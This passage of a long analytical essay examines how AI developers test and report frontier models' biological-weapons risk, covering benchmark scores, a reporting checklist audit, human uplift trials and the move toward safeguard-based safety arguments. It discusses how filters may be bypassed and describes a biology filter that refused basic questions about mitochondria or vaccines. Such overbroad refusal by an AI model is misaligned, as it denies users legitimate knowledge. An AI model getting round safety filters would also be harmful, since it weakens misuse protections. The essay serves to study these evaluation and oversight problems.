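On ProtocolQA, almost every version of o3 did worse than the median scientist. This is evidence for OpenAI's conclusion, and Stein-Perlman overlooked it. The exception was a version that could browse the web and did not refuse dangerous questions. It is probably the closest to what someone would have after getting past the safeguards, although OpenAI warned that online discussion of the benchmark might have inflated the scores. (OpenAI had put the experts' consensus at 57% in its o1 card, and did not explain the change to 54% in its account of the test.)

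Some results were concerning and others were not, which roughly fits "on the cusp". But nobody outside OpenAI could tell how close o3 was to the threshold. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some of o3's successors to reach "High", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent that rating the following month. Readers of the April card would have known to expect this, but not which score would trigger it.

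Google DeepMind explained even less. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published only six multiple-choice results, which it compared only with other Gemini models' scores. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it would be safe even if it was stronger.

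Reed and colleagues later added the missing expert scores from other published work. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three any difference was plausibly within the margin of error. Google's chart had shown only that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones.

The comparison is unfair on the VCT, as Reed and colleagues note. Gemini took the single-answer version, while the experts' 22.1% comes from the much harder multiple-response version. OpenAI's human average of 40% would be a better comparison, since OpenAI also used the single-answer format and both companies had an early set of questions. But Gemini scored above or close to the experts on all five other tests.

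These five were parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP, which Ho and Berg considered weak evidence about real weapons work. The five do not show that Gemini was dangerous or give any reason to think it was safe. Google DeepMind's conclusion therefore depended on red-teaming results it did not publish.

Stein-Perlman also called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd: the five-times threshold in the planning trial and the requirement to match or beat the experts on at least 27 of the 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 had done so on 17.

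A model exactly as good as the PhD-level experts would beat them on about half the questions, which is 16 or 17, so Opus 4's score is what such a model would get. If there are no ties and each question is a coin toss, the model would reach 27 only about once in 6,000 attempts. Anthropic was trying to find out whether the model could stand in for an expert, and 27 was far too high a threshold for that purpose.

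### How hard the companies tried

Stein-Perlman also believed that the companies underestimated their models' capabilities because of poor elicitation. Anthropic had scored an earlier version of Claude at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR, an independent testing organisation, got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%.

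Stein-Perlman admitted to cherry-picking these examples, and none is about biology. Outsiders found some of the problems by running the tests themselves, which they can't do with a private set of biology questions.

Anthropic published one biology result that shows how much the scoring method matters. SecureBio had written questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, as a rough proxy for the ability to design new weapons. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, and 0.81 when only the best of its 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic published both figures but preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. This argument is sensible when there is no way to check an answer, but weaker for a laboratory step that visibly works or fails, because the attacker can try one suggestion after another.

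### Marking reports against a checklist

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists what a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. Its 28 items cover how the test relates to a threat, how its makers built and graded it, how the company elicited the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with humans, and how the company interpreted the findings. Some items are alternatives, such as the separate sets for human and automatic grading, so no more than 23 can apply to a single test. This is presumably why Reed and colleagues give 23 as the total.

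Three reviewers examined the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two reviewers separately marked every relevant item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and recorded their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases. Only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

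For 16 of the 23 items, at least one test in the three reports earned credit, full for eight items and partial for the other eight. No test earned any credit for the remaining seven. The total of 16 makes the reports look better than they are because it combines the best parts of all three, and individual tests did much worse.

| Report | Test | Items at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, short answers | 11 of 20 |
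| o3 | Long questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Parts of LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and WMDP (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

Much of the missing information would have been easy to add. All three companies used some form of the VCT, but Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result without a human score, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave a human score without confidence intervals.

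The seven items that nobody met include providing a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish one redacted question, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 study. STREAM also lets a company withhold a sensitive detail and still earn credit if an outside party who has seen it vouches for the testing.

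The most important omission is a statement of what evidence would have counted against the company's conclusion, because without it readers can't tell whether the tests influenced the decision. Anthropic came closest to providing one by giving a threshold for most of its tests, but it did not explain how the results would combine. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance a set of results that would signal more risk than expected. Companies could later revise this set and would not have to bind themselves to a formula.

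### o3 and o1 on two versions of one test

One of the worked examples shows why a checklist should ask about a test's format, which can hide a difference between models. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer VCT, which tests how well a model solves problems in virology experiments. SecureBio later ran both models on the multiple-response version, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier single-answer format may be saturated.

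The ceiling may be 59%, but that would mean about four in ten questions were impossible to answer correctly, which doesn't fit well with SecureBio's careful review.

Chance could explain part of the difference. OpenAI used 350 questions, so if the two models' errors were unrelated, the 95% margin on the gap between them was about 7 points. o3 could therefore have had a modest true lead despite the tie. If SecureBio used all 322 questions of the finished test, its 9-point gap had a margin of about 7.5 points, so there was probably a true gap, but it could have been quite small. Both margins are probably too wide, because the models answered the same questions. The early question set also differed slightly from the final one. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the card, but it could have warned that the version it used was easier. It gave that kind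 of explanation when it changed the format of ProtocolQA.

### The limits of a checklist

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM rates how a test is reported, not the test itself. A company could describe ProtocolQA perfectly, including its planted errors and multiple-choice answers, and the test would still be a poor guide to what an attacker could do. STREAM's criteria include whether a report states what result would raise concern, and Anthropic's did, giving a threshold of 27 out of 33. STREAM does not cover whether that threshold makes sense, so someone like Stein-Perlman has to raise the question.

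The count of 16 items also weights every item equally, so the number of questions in a test counts as much as the evidence that would change the company's mind. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that others could reasonably have marked some items differently. They also left out uplift studies and red-teaming, which the first version of STREAM does not cover. The audit therefore excluded Anthropic's planning trial and Google DeepMind's red-teaming, which were among the main grounds for the companies' conclusions.

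Before finalising the scores, Reed and colleagues sent their judgements to each company's safety team and considered any objections. They put the details in files accompanying the paper.

The standard does not seem to be widely used. GovAI, the research organisation where two of the three auditors work, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its researchers proposed STREAM, but does not claim that anyone has adopted it. No system card from 2026 appears to cite STREAM, although a company could follow parts of the checklist without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) still reported the company's short-answer ProtocolQA.

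Reporting is poor well beyond biology. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results, the outside group had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developer none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score, so readers had no other score to check it against. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have seldom taken up reporting checklists, which add work, and they built a system that fills in much of the record automatically.

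### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

By the time Reed and colleagues published their audit, the leading companies had changed their argument for why their models were safe. A developer can claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards prevent people from misusing that ability. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, August 2025) describes a rapid move to the second argument. Anthropic made the change in May with Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI also made it in August, for Grok 4, which it had released in July. All four now accepted that their strongest model might have dangerous biology abilities.

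This position was easier to defend because the companies no longer had to argue that a model which beat virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was harmless. But they now had to show that automatic filters would stop dangerous answers, and that criminals could not steal the model and run it without filters.

According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of their filters and decent evidence that these were hard to defeat, though not a complete case, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It also reported that Grok refused almost all harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman noted that the model did not refuse direct questions about making a well-known chemical weapon. xAI may have intended its safeguards to be narrower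 than its description implied.

The claims about theft had less support. xAI said its security would stop a motivated attacker without a state's backing, which Stein-Perlman found very implausible. OpenAI gave no substantive details. Google DeepMind's claim was believable but modest, and Stein-Perlman thought the protection was too low for its current models. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised cybercriminals, but its standard excluded many insiders with access to the systems that handle the model. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a hacker could often get in through such an insider, and that Anthropic had added the exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard.

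Outsiders can check these claims less easily than a benchmark score. Anyone with a public benchmark and access to the model can repeat the test, and Reed and colleagues needed only published expert scores to change the meaning of Google's chart. An outsider can show that a filter fails by getting past it once, but many failed attempts don't prove that it works. Companies may also switch the filters off for some customers, and Stein-Perlman found it unclear whether the filters were always on. Outsiders can't test a company's protection against theft without trying to break in. STREAM is little help here, because it covers which safeguards were active during a capability test but not how well they work.

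Developers' decisions now depend less on capability tests, though the tests still matter for weaker models without the strongest safeguards and for higher thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical". In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, OpenAI treated all three models in the family as "High" in biology, including the cheapest. It based its case for releasing them on safeguards that it said sufficiently minimised the risk. A company that rates a whole family "High" avoids the kind of borderline rule-out that Anthropic had to defend for Sonnet 4.

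Anthropic based its overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on the claim that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model. To check whether Opus 4.8 is safe on these grounds, a reader must therefore read the report on the stronger model and judge whether Anthropic was right about it.

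## Wet-lab and computer-based trials of 2025 and 2026

The audits of 2025 dealt mostly with benchmarks. In late 2025 and 2026, several research groups published full papers on trials with human participants. Readers of these papers could recover the counts behind a percentage, see which rules had changed during the trial, and sometimes find mistakes that would not have been visible in a system card.

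### Two small pilots

Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot of 2024 found no uplift, and participants did well with or without Claude. Groups this small give only a very rough estimate of the success rate. Even if all four members of a group passed, the true rate could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic took the participants' success as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. The protocols were basic, so this may not hold for difficult virology.

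Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a similar pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave five of them ChatGPT o1 and internet access, and the other five internet access only. Both groups had to make harmless laboratory bacteria produce a particular protein, which took about three days. Three of the five AI users succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the other five. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

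The paper by Romero-Severson and colleagues contains a small arithmetic error. One person in the control group finished on the first attempt and one more on the second, but the paper gives the total as three out of five instead of two. The AI group's total was four. The comparison is inconclusive with either figure, but readers could notice the error only because the paper reports each attempt separately.

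Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the control group look more capable than it was. Romero-Severson's team concluded that a good trial needs a task almost nobody can finish without AI. They also argued that people vary too much for such trials to aim for statistical significance, so researchers should instead record in detail where participants fail and how they use the model. Those records are useful, but they can't show whether a model raises the success rate, which a company needs to know before release.

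### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger laboratory trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's conclusions about o1-preview, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

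Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five harmless tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. This made the control group's tools more like the older ones that the developers' thresholds mostly refer to. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

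The team's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the internet group (P = 0.759).

With 153 people in two groups of nearly equal size, those percentages can only mean 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, and the paper confirms these counts. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is

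√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a rough 95% confidence interval from 8.8 points worse with AI to 6.1 points better. This approximation is unreliable when only nine people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better.

The P-value is high because the test was one-sided. If AI made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of the nine people who succeeded in the AI group about 76% of the time.

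### The floor effect

The tasks were much harder than the team had expected. It had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. The confidence interval excludes gains as large as the team or the survey respondents expected, so the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the large boost that informed people had expected.

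The trial is much weaker evidence against a small gain than against a large one. When almost everyone fails, both groups' success rates are near zero and a real difference is hard to detect, which is known as a floor effect. Given the internet group's five successes, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. If AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have missed it. Hong and colleagues estimated the trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success at about 36%.

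Los Alamos advised choosing a task that people can't finish without AI, but such a task reveals uplift only if a fair number of people can finish it with AI. Anthropic's pilot was too easy and Active Site's main outcome was too hard, and neither team could have been sure of this without running a trial.

The separate tasks are more informative. The counts below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

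| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 63 | 59 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.759 |

Growing cells was the only task on which AI came close to a significant effect, and the only core task without a floor effect. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks, whereas OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons in its GPT-4 study. A Bonferroni correction would have required a P-value below 0.0125. The paper reports every P-value, so readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

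Outside readers can also check a paper's discussion against its methods. Hong and colleagues write that success at growing cells without AI was much higher than anticipated, but their sample-size calculation had assumed a 53% success rate, and the actual rate was 55%. They may have meant that it was higher than other people anticipated.

### Progress short of success

Most participants failed the harder tasks, so how far they got before failing may be more informative than the final result. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

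The 22 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through a whole task. The results also depend on which steps are compared. For producing the virus, the team had registered an intermediate milestone in advance, and ten people in each group reached it. The step-by-step analysis instead used a lower cut-off, which more people in the AI group reached.

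A second analysis estimated the probability that AI helped people get further in each task, with estimates ranging from 81% to 96%. These are the probabilities of a benefit of any size, given the data and some starting assumptions. They are suggestive, but at the lowest estimate there is still almost a one in five chance that AI did not help on that task.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, although the AI group actually did slightly worse. The estimate shows a gain because the model also uses results from the tasks on which AI users did better. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all the tasks, but the DNA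 results give some reason to doubt that it does.

Usage records help explain the small gains. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. About 40% of AI users never uploaded a photograph, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

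Hong and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. The models may have been poor at teaching physical skills, or the novices may not have known how to use them well. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and those who used it more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a worst-case estimate, since a determined attacker might spend much longer learning to use the models.

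### Changes to the trial and its funding

The team changed some rules after registering the trial. It lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original threshold, because it had given participants too little starting material to reach that threshold. It also replaced its planned statistical test, which is unreliable when few people succeed. It made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favour a particular result. A short summary of the trial would probably have left out these changes.

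The trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Anthropic had said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Forum, together with Sentinel Bio. AI companies therefore helped pay for a trial whose main result was reassuring about their products. Staff from six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also helped design or run it.

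Hong and colleagues write that the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The authors declared no competing interests. The advance registration, blinded assessment and public analysis code make it hard to see how a funder could have shaped the main result after the trial began. A funder could have had more influence earlier, over the choice of tasks, which turned out to be so hard that the trial was likely to miss a moderate effect. The paper contains no evidence that anyone intended this, and the team's own forecasts were far too optimistic.

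### The "4.16 times" result

A computer-based study of novices seemed to find the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The participants used models of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but they answered questions and wrote code instead of working in a laboratory.

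The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.05 and an accuracy of 50% means odds of 1. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about 3.5 times as high. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows as scores rise. If the internet group had been right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant an accuracy of 81% with AI, only 1.6 times as high.

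The gain is still large. On the VCT, the virology benchmark, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. But the ratio between the scores is high partly because the first is close to what guessing would produce on questions of this type, and novices with AI got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong.

The tasks also make a gain likely. Most were benchmark questions, and the models often did better alone than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. In about 80% of the cases Zhang's team coded, participants had asked the models for direct answers. The trial therefore measured, to a considerable extent, how much of a model's own score novices could retain when passing on its answers. It shows that people without biology training can get specialist answers from a chatbot, though they lose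 some of them. It provides little evidence about whether they could use the answers in a laboratory.

Participants had up to an hour and a half for most of the benchmark questions. The 13-hour limit that Zhang and colleagues emphasise applied to a single long virology task. AI did not help on that task, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. All of them had received the key scientific paper, which may have removed the need for AI. The instructions also left out a required section by mistake.

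The time limits may also explain some of the advantage that novices with AI reportedly had over experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90.

### The people behind the percentages

Only ten people answered the benchmark questions. Each answered some with AI and some without, so differences in ability should largely cancel out, but ten people are a weak basis for conclusions about novices in general. Most of those who did the written tasks were in-person staff. The participants were beginners in biology, but some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which may be one reason the group got more from the models than Active Site's participants did.

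The full paper lists the participants' backgrounds and prints examples of their notes. Two of the ten "non-STEM" participants had studied computing. One participant working without AI mentioned drawing on "past wet lab work", which is surprising in a group of biology novices. Such experience would help the control group, so the study would tend to underestimate the gain from AI.

Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. On the task with the largest gap, the average scores were 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without. If each person either passed or failed, these scores correspond to 7 of 9 people and 1 of 6, matching the 15 people listed for that task. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, so it is fairly good evidence that AI helped with that task, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

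Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards barely hinder misuse. The percentage can't refer to individual participants, because the study had only 57 and all the percentages in that column of the results fit a total of 77 (89.6% is 69 of 77). The team may have counted people once for each benchmark they worked on, in which case a few people could account for much of the figure.

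The measure is also weak. An AI system read the participants' notes and marked whether they had complained about safeguards, but someone who met a refusal might not have written it down. The same system recorded "LLM refusal" in 22% of the cases without AI, where no model could have refused, so either the label means something else or the marking was unreliable.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, objects more simply that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger safeguards, so an absence of refusals is unsurprising. This is probably true of many of them. The post goes too far in treating the long virology task as the only one with potential for misuse, since other tests covered work with human pathogens. It also attributes the large gain partly to the 13-hour limit, which applied to a task with no gain. But its main complaint is fair, because the paper's headline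 gives a ratio without the low scores behind it, and the paper's discussion moves from answering questions to lowering the barriers to biological weapons.

### Novices and experts

Active Site and Zhang's team both studied novices, which fits the companies' lower thresholds for biology. Some biosecurity writers think this is the wrong group to study. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. AI might therefore become dangerous in expert hands well before it can guide a beginner through a whole project, and a trial that finds little benefit for novices may reassure people after that has already happened.

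SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes the related prediction that the first people to misuse AI in this way would probably be almost capable already and need only a little help. Past cases give this some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists in its biological weapons programme, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

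The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to cause a pandemic, a country of 300 million people has about 300 of them, but only 0.2 would be expected among its 200,000 biology PhDs. This assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to have such intentions, and it ignores how much more likely an expert is to succeed. Both groups matter, but they are relevant to different thresholds. Active Site's result is relevant to OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's CB-1, but it provides almost no evidence about CB-2, which concerns a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon.

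Expert trials are harder to run because a new postdoc and a senior virologist differ far more than two beginners do. One solution is to compare each expert's performance on one task with AI and a similar task without it, as Zhang did with ten novices. Half should start with AI and half without, in case practice on the first task helps with the second.

### Why benchmarks keep a place

SecureBio ranks benchmarks and similar tests above theoretical arguments but below real-world trials, and gives cost as the main reason for companies to keep using them. Developing a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on each new model costs much less. A trial with enough participants costs millions and takes months. Active Site published its trial results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then.

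SecureBio builds benchmarks, including the VCT, so it has an interest in defending them. But it is frank about their weaknesses, and its argument about cost is hard to dispute. It considers Active Site's trial the only laboratory trial so far that was large enough, and warns that readers may take a null result to mean "no risk" when the trial's design could not have detected the risk.

Trials and benchmarks could also be used together. Researchers could search a trial's records for points where a model failed to help participants, then check whether a benchmark shows the same weakness. If it does, a better score from the next model would be a sign that it would help people more, without the expense of another trial. Active Site's DNA task is an obvious candidate, because the models' incorrect sequences hindered participants and models have since improved on the older cloning benchmark. The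 improvement does not prove that novices would now succeed, since they would still have to do the physical work, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 result applies to current models.

### Proposed standards for trials

STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used for their audit, does not cover uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, offers 33 guidelines meant to fill this gap. Under these guidelines, researchers should keep the model version fixed, check whether the control group secretly uses AI, report effect sizes with confidence intervals, and state which people, tasks and models the results apply to. They should also publish enough about the models, prompts and analysis for others to check the work.

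Active Site does well by these standards. It blocked AI use in the control group and asked about cheating afterwards. Four people admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. But Active Site added new models partway through, as did Zhang and colleagues. Keeping the same models throughout would make the cause of any effect clearer, but people might already have stopped using those models by the end of the trial.

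One of the proposals could make safety trials more likely to miss a real effect. To reduce false alarms, the guidelines set the threshold for a new causal claim at P = 0.005 instead of 0.05. If Active Site had planned its trial with that threshold, the power to detect the large effect it expected would have fallen from 90% to about 66%. Restoring the power to 90% would have required about 125 people per group instead of 75. In a trial meant to warn of danger, using a stricter threshold without a larger sample repeats the problem with OpenAI's correction in 2024.

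Gupta and colleagues, whose rule for judging a material gain was discussed with the GPT-4 study, also propose criteria for who should take part. For biology, a participant must have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not have finished a degree in the field. Most of the ten people who answered Zhang's benchmark questions, among them graduates in English and film, would probably have too little training to qualify. Only some of Active Site's participants would qualify. Results for "novices" can therefore differ partly because researchers use the word for different people.

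In their own trial, Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons, although the models sometimes gave expert-level instructions in the other areas too. They recommend treating such instructions as an early warning, separate from a confirmed finding of risk. By the same distinction, the progress on intermediate steps in Active Site's trial would be a reason to run another trial with easier tasks or more time.

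## Critics who say developers overstate the danger

Most of the critics discussed so far accuse developers of calling a model safe on weak evidence. Others say that developers and safety researchers call models dangerous on weak evidence, and that this leads to bad laws and needless restrictions. Both groups object to many of the same things, including small samples, missing comparisons and tests that outsiders can't inspect.

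### The 2023 dispute over control groups

In 2023, Soice and colleagues asked three groups of three or four students without scientific training to see how far chatbots could help them plan a biological attack. They concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the experiment had no control group using only the internet.

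Studies like this one started an argument online. Some defenders agreed that good science needs a control group but thought the results still justified temporary regulation while researchers ran better trials. Opponents replied that a study without a control group was no evidence that chatbots increase the risk, and that temporary rules rarely go away.

Critics and defenders were partly disagreeing about the word "evidence". In the loose sense, a result is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The students' success barely qualifies, because a chatbot that repeated what any search engine could find would have produced much the same result. Defenders also argued that a chatbot could matter just by saving effort, since more people attempt something when it is easy. That may be true, but it is also a claim about chatbots compared with search engines,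 so testing it requires a control group.

RAND's trial, with 45 participants, did have a control group, and it found no significant benefit from chatbots.

### Peppin and colleagues on weak threat models

Peppin and colleagues reviewed this research and asked whether it justified the attention governments were giving the subject. They looked at two threat models, or accounts of how AI could lead to an attack. In the first, a chatbot helps someone find information and make plans. In the second, specialised biology software, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, helps someone design a new biological agent.

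Their main objection to the first was that information is only an early step, which was much like Walsh's objection to OpenAI's study. To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the right information and a 0.1% chance of managing everything else. The overall chance of success is 0.05%, and perfect information would only double it to 0.1%. A model that helped with the later steps could do far more harm, but the early studies did not test those steps.

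They argued that the specialised tools in the second threat model were still unreliable, lacked data and needed expert users. They concluded that the danger lay in the future, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Several worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in lighter rules. Others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The review makes the mistake that Marcus found in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, treating a non-significant result as a sign of little or no effect. It also claims more than its own table supports. According to the caption, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but the entry for Anthropic's Claude 3 is "minor uplift", with unclear significance. Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three of those studies, so they were not very independent.

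The claim that chatbots add nothing meaningful to what people can find on the internet no longer fits the evidence. Models now beat virologists on questions designed to be hard to look up, and the novices in Zhang's study were far more accurate with AI than with the internet alone.

A later result also weakens the advice to worry about specialised models instead of general ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a general model, could predict whether modified shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble. It did better than a specialised protein model, although Anthropic used the specialised model in only a basic way and had no human scores for comparison.

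The call to study the whole chain has held up much better. Active Site's laboratory trial studied several of the steps, and its main result was that novices showed no detectable gain. This was closer to what Peppin and colleagues had expected than to what the alarmed forecasters had predicted.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

The dispute began to affect ordinary users on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra filters, including one for biology. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It said it added the biology filter because it was still concerned.

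When the filter blocked a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Fortune (2026) contrasted this notice with a separate limit on AI research, which at first weakened Fable's answers while users were not notified. Software developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

Fable's filter was very broad. Journalists at The Verge found that the model would not explain mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, hay fever or how asthma drugs work, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). Opus 4.8 could answer nearly all of these questions, so most people could still get an answer, but from a weaker model. Silicon Canals reported that a disease-modelling researcher triggered the filter in new coding sessions by typing only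 "Hello".

IT之家 reported that Fable was noticeably more willing to discuss chemistry than biology. This is odd given Anthropic's own results, in which chemistry specialists rated the model's help higher than the median rating in biology. A possible explanation is that a disease, unlike a chemical, can spread from person to person, so a mistake in biology could do far more harm.

### The anonymous biologist's essay

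In mid-June an anonymous biologist published *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* as a guest essay in the writer Cremieux's newsletter. The American government had just used an export-control directive to force Fable offline. The biologist thought Anthropic was partly to blame because it had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and feared similar treatment for biology.

The essay is an argument by an author whose credentials nobody can check. Its sponsor, Mechanize, builds tests and training tasks for AI companies, and the author quotes Mechanize's essays to support it. But readers can compare many of the specific objections with Anthropic's system card.

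The main objection is that outsiders can't inspect the biology tests. One critic names three tests and complains that it isn't known what data went into them, how Anthropic ran them or how it graded the answers. The critic also doubts that a fourth, the multiple-choice Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), measures risk at all.

| Test | Published in the card | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Score of 0.56; expert average of 0.221 | The model's answers |
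| Two long virology tasks | Scores of 0.77 and 0.91; 0.80 counts as notable | The tasks and the grading rubric |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Success on 2 of 10 targets; two levels of concern | The designs and the detailed criteria |
| RNA sequence design | Time limit, computing budget, number of attempts, scoring method, 57 human participants | The sequences and the property measured |

The author is mostly right about the virology and screening tests, but wrong to say nothing is known about the RNA test. Anthropic and its partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had a good reason to keep the sequences private, because publishing them could have spoiled the test.

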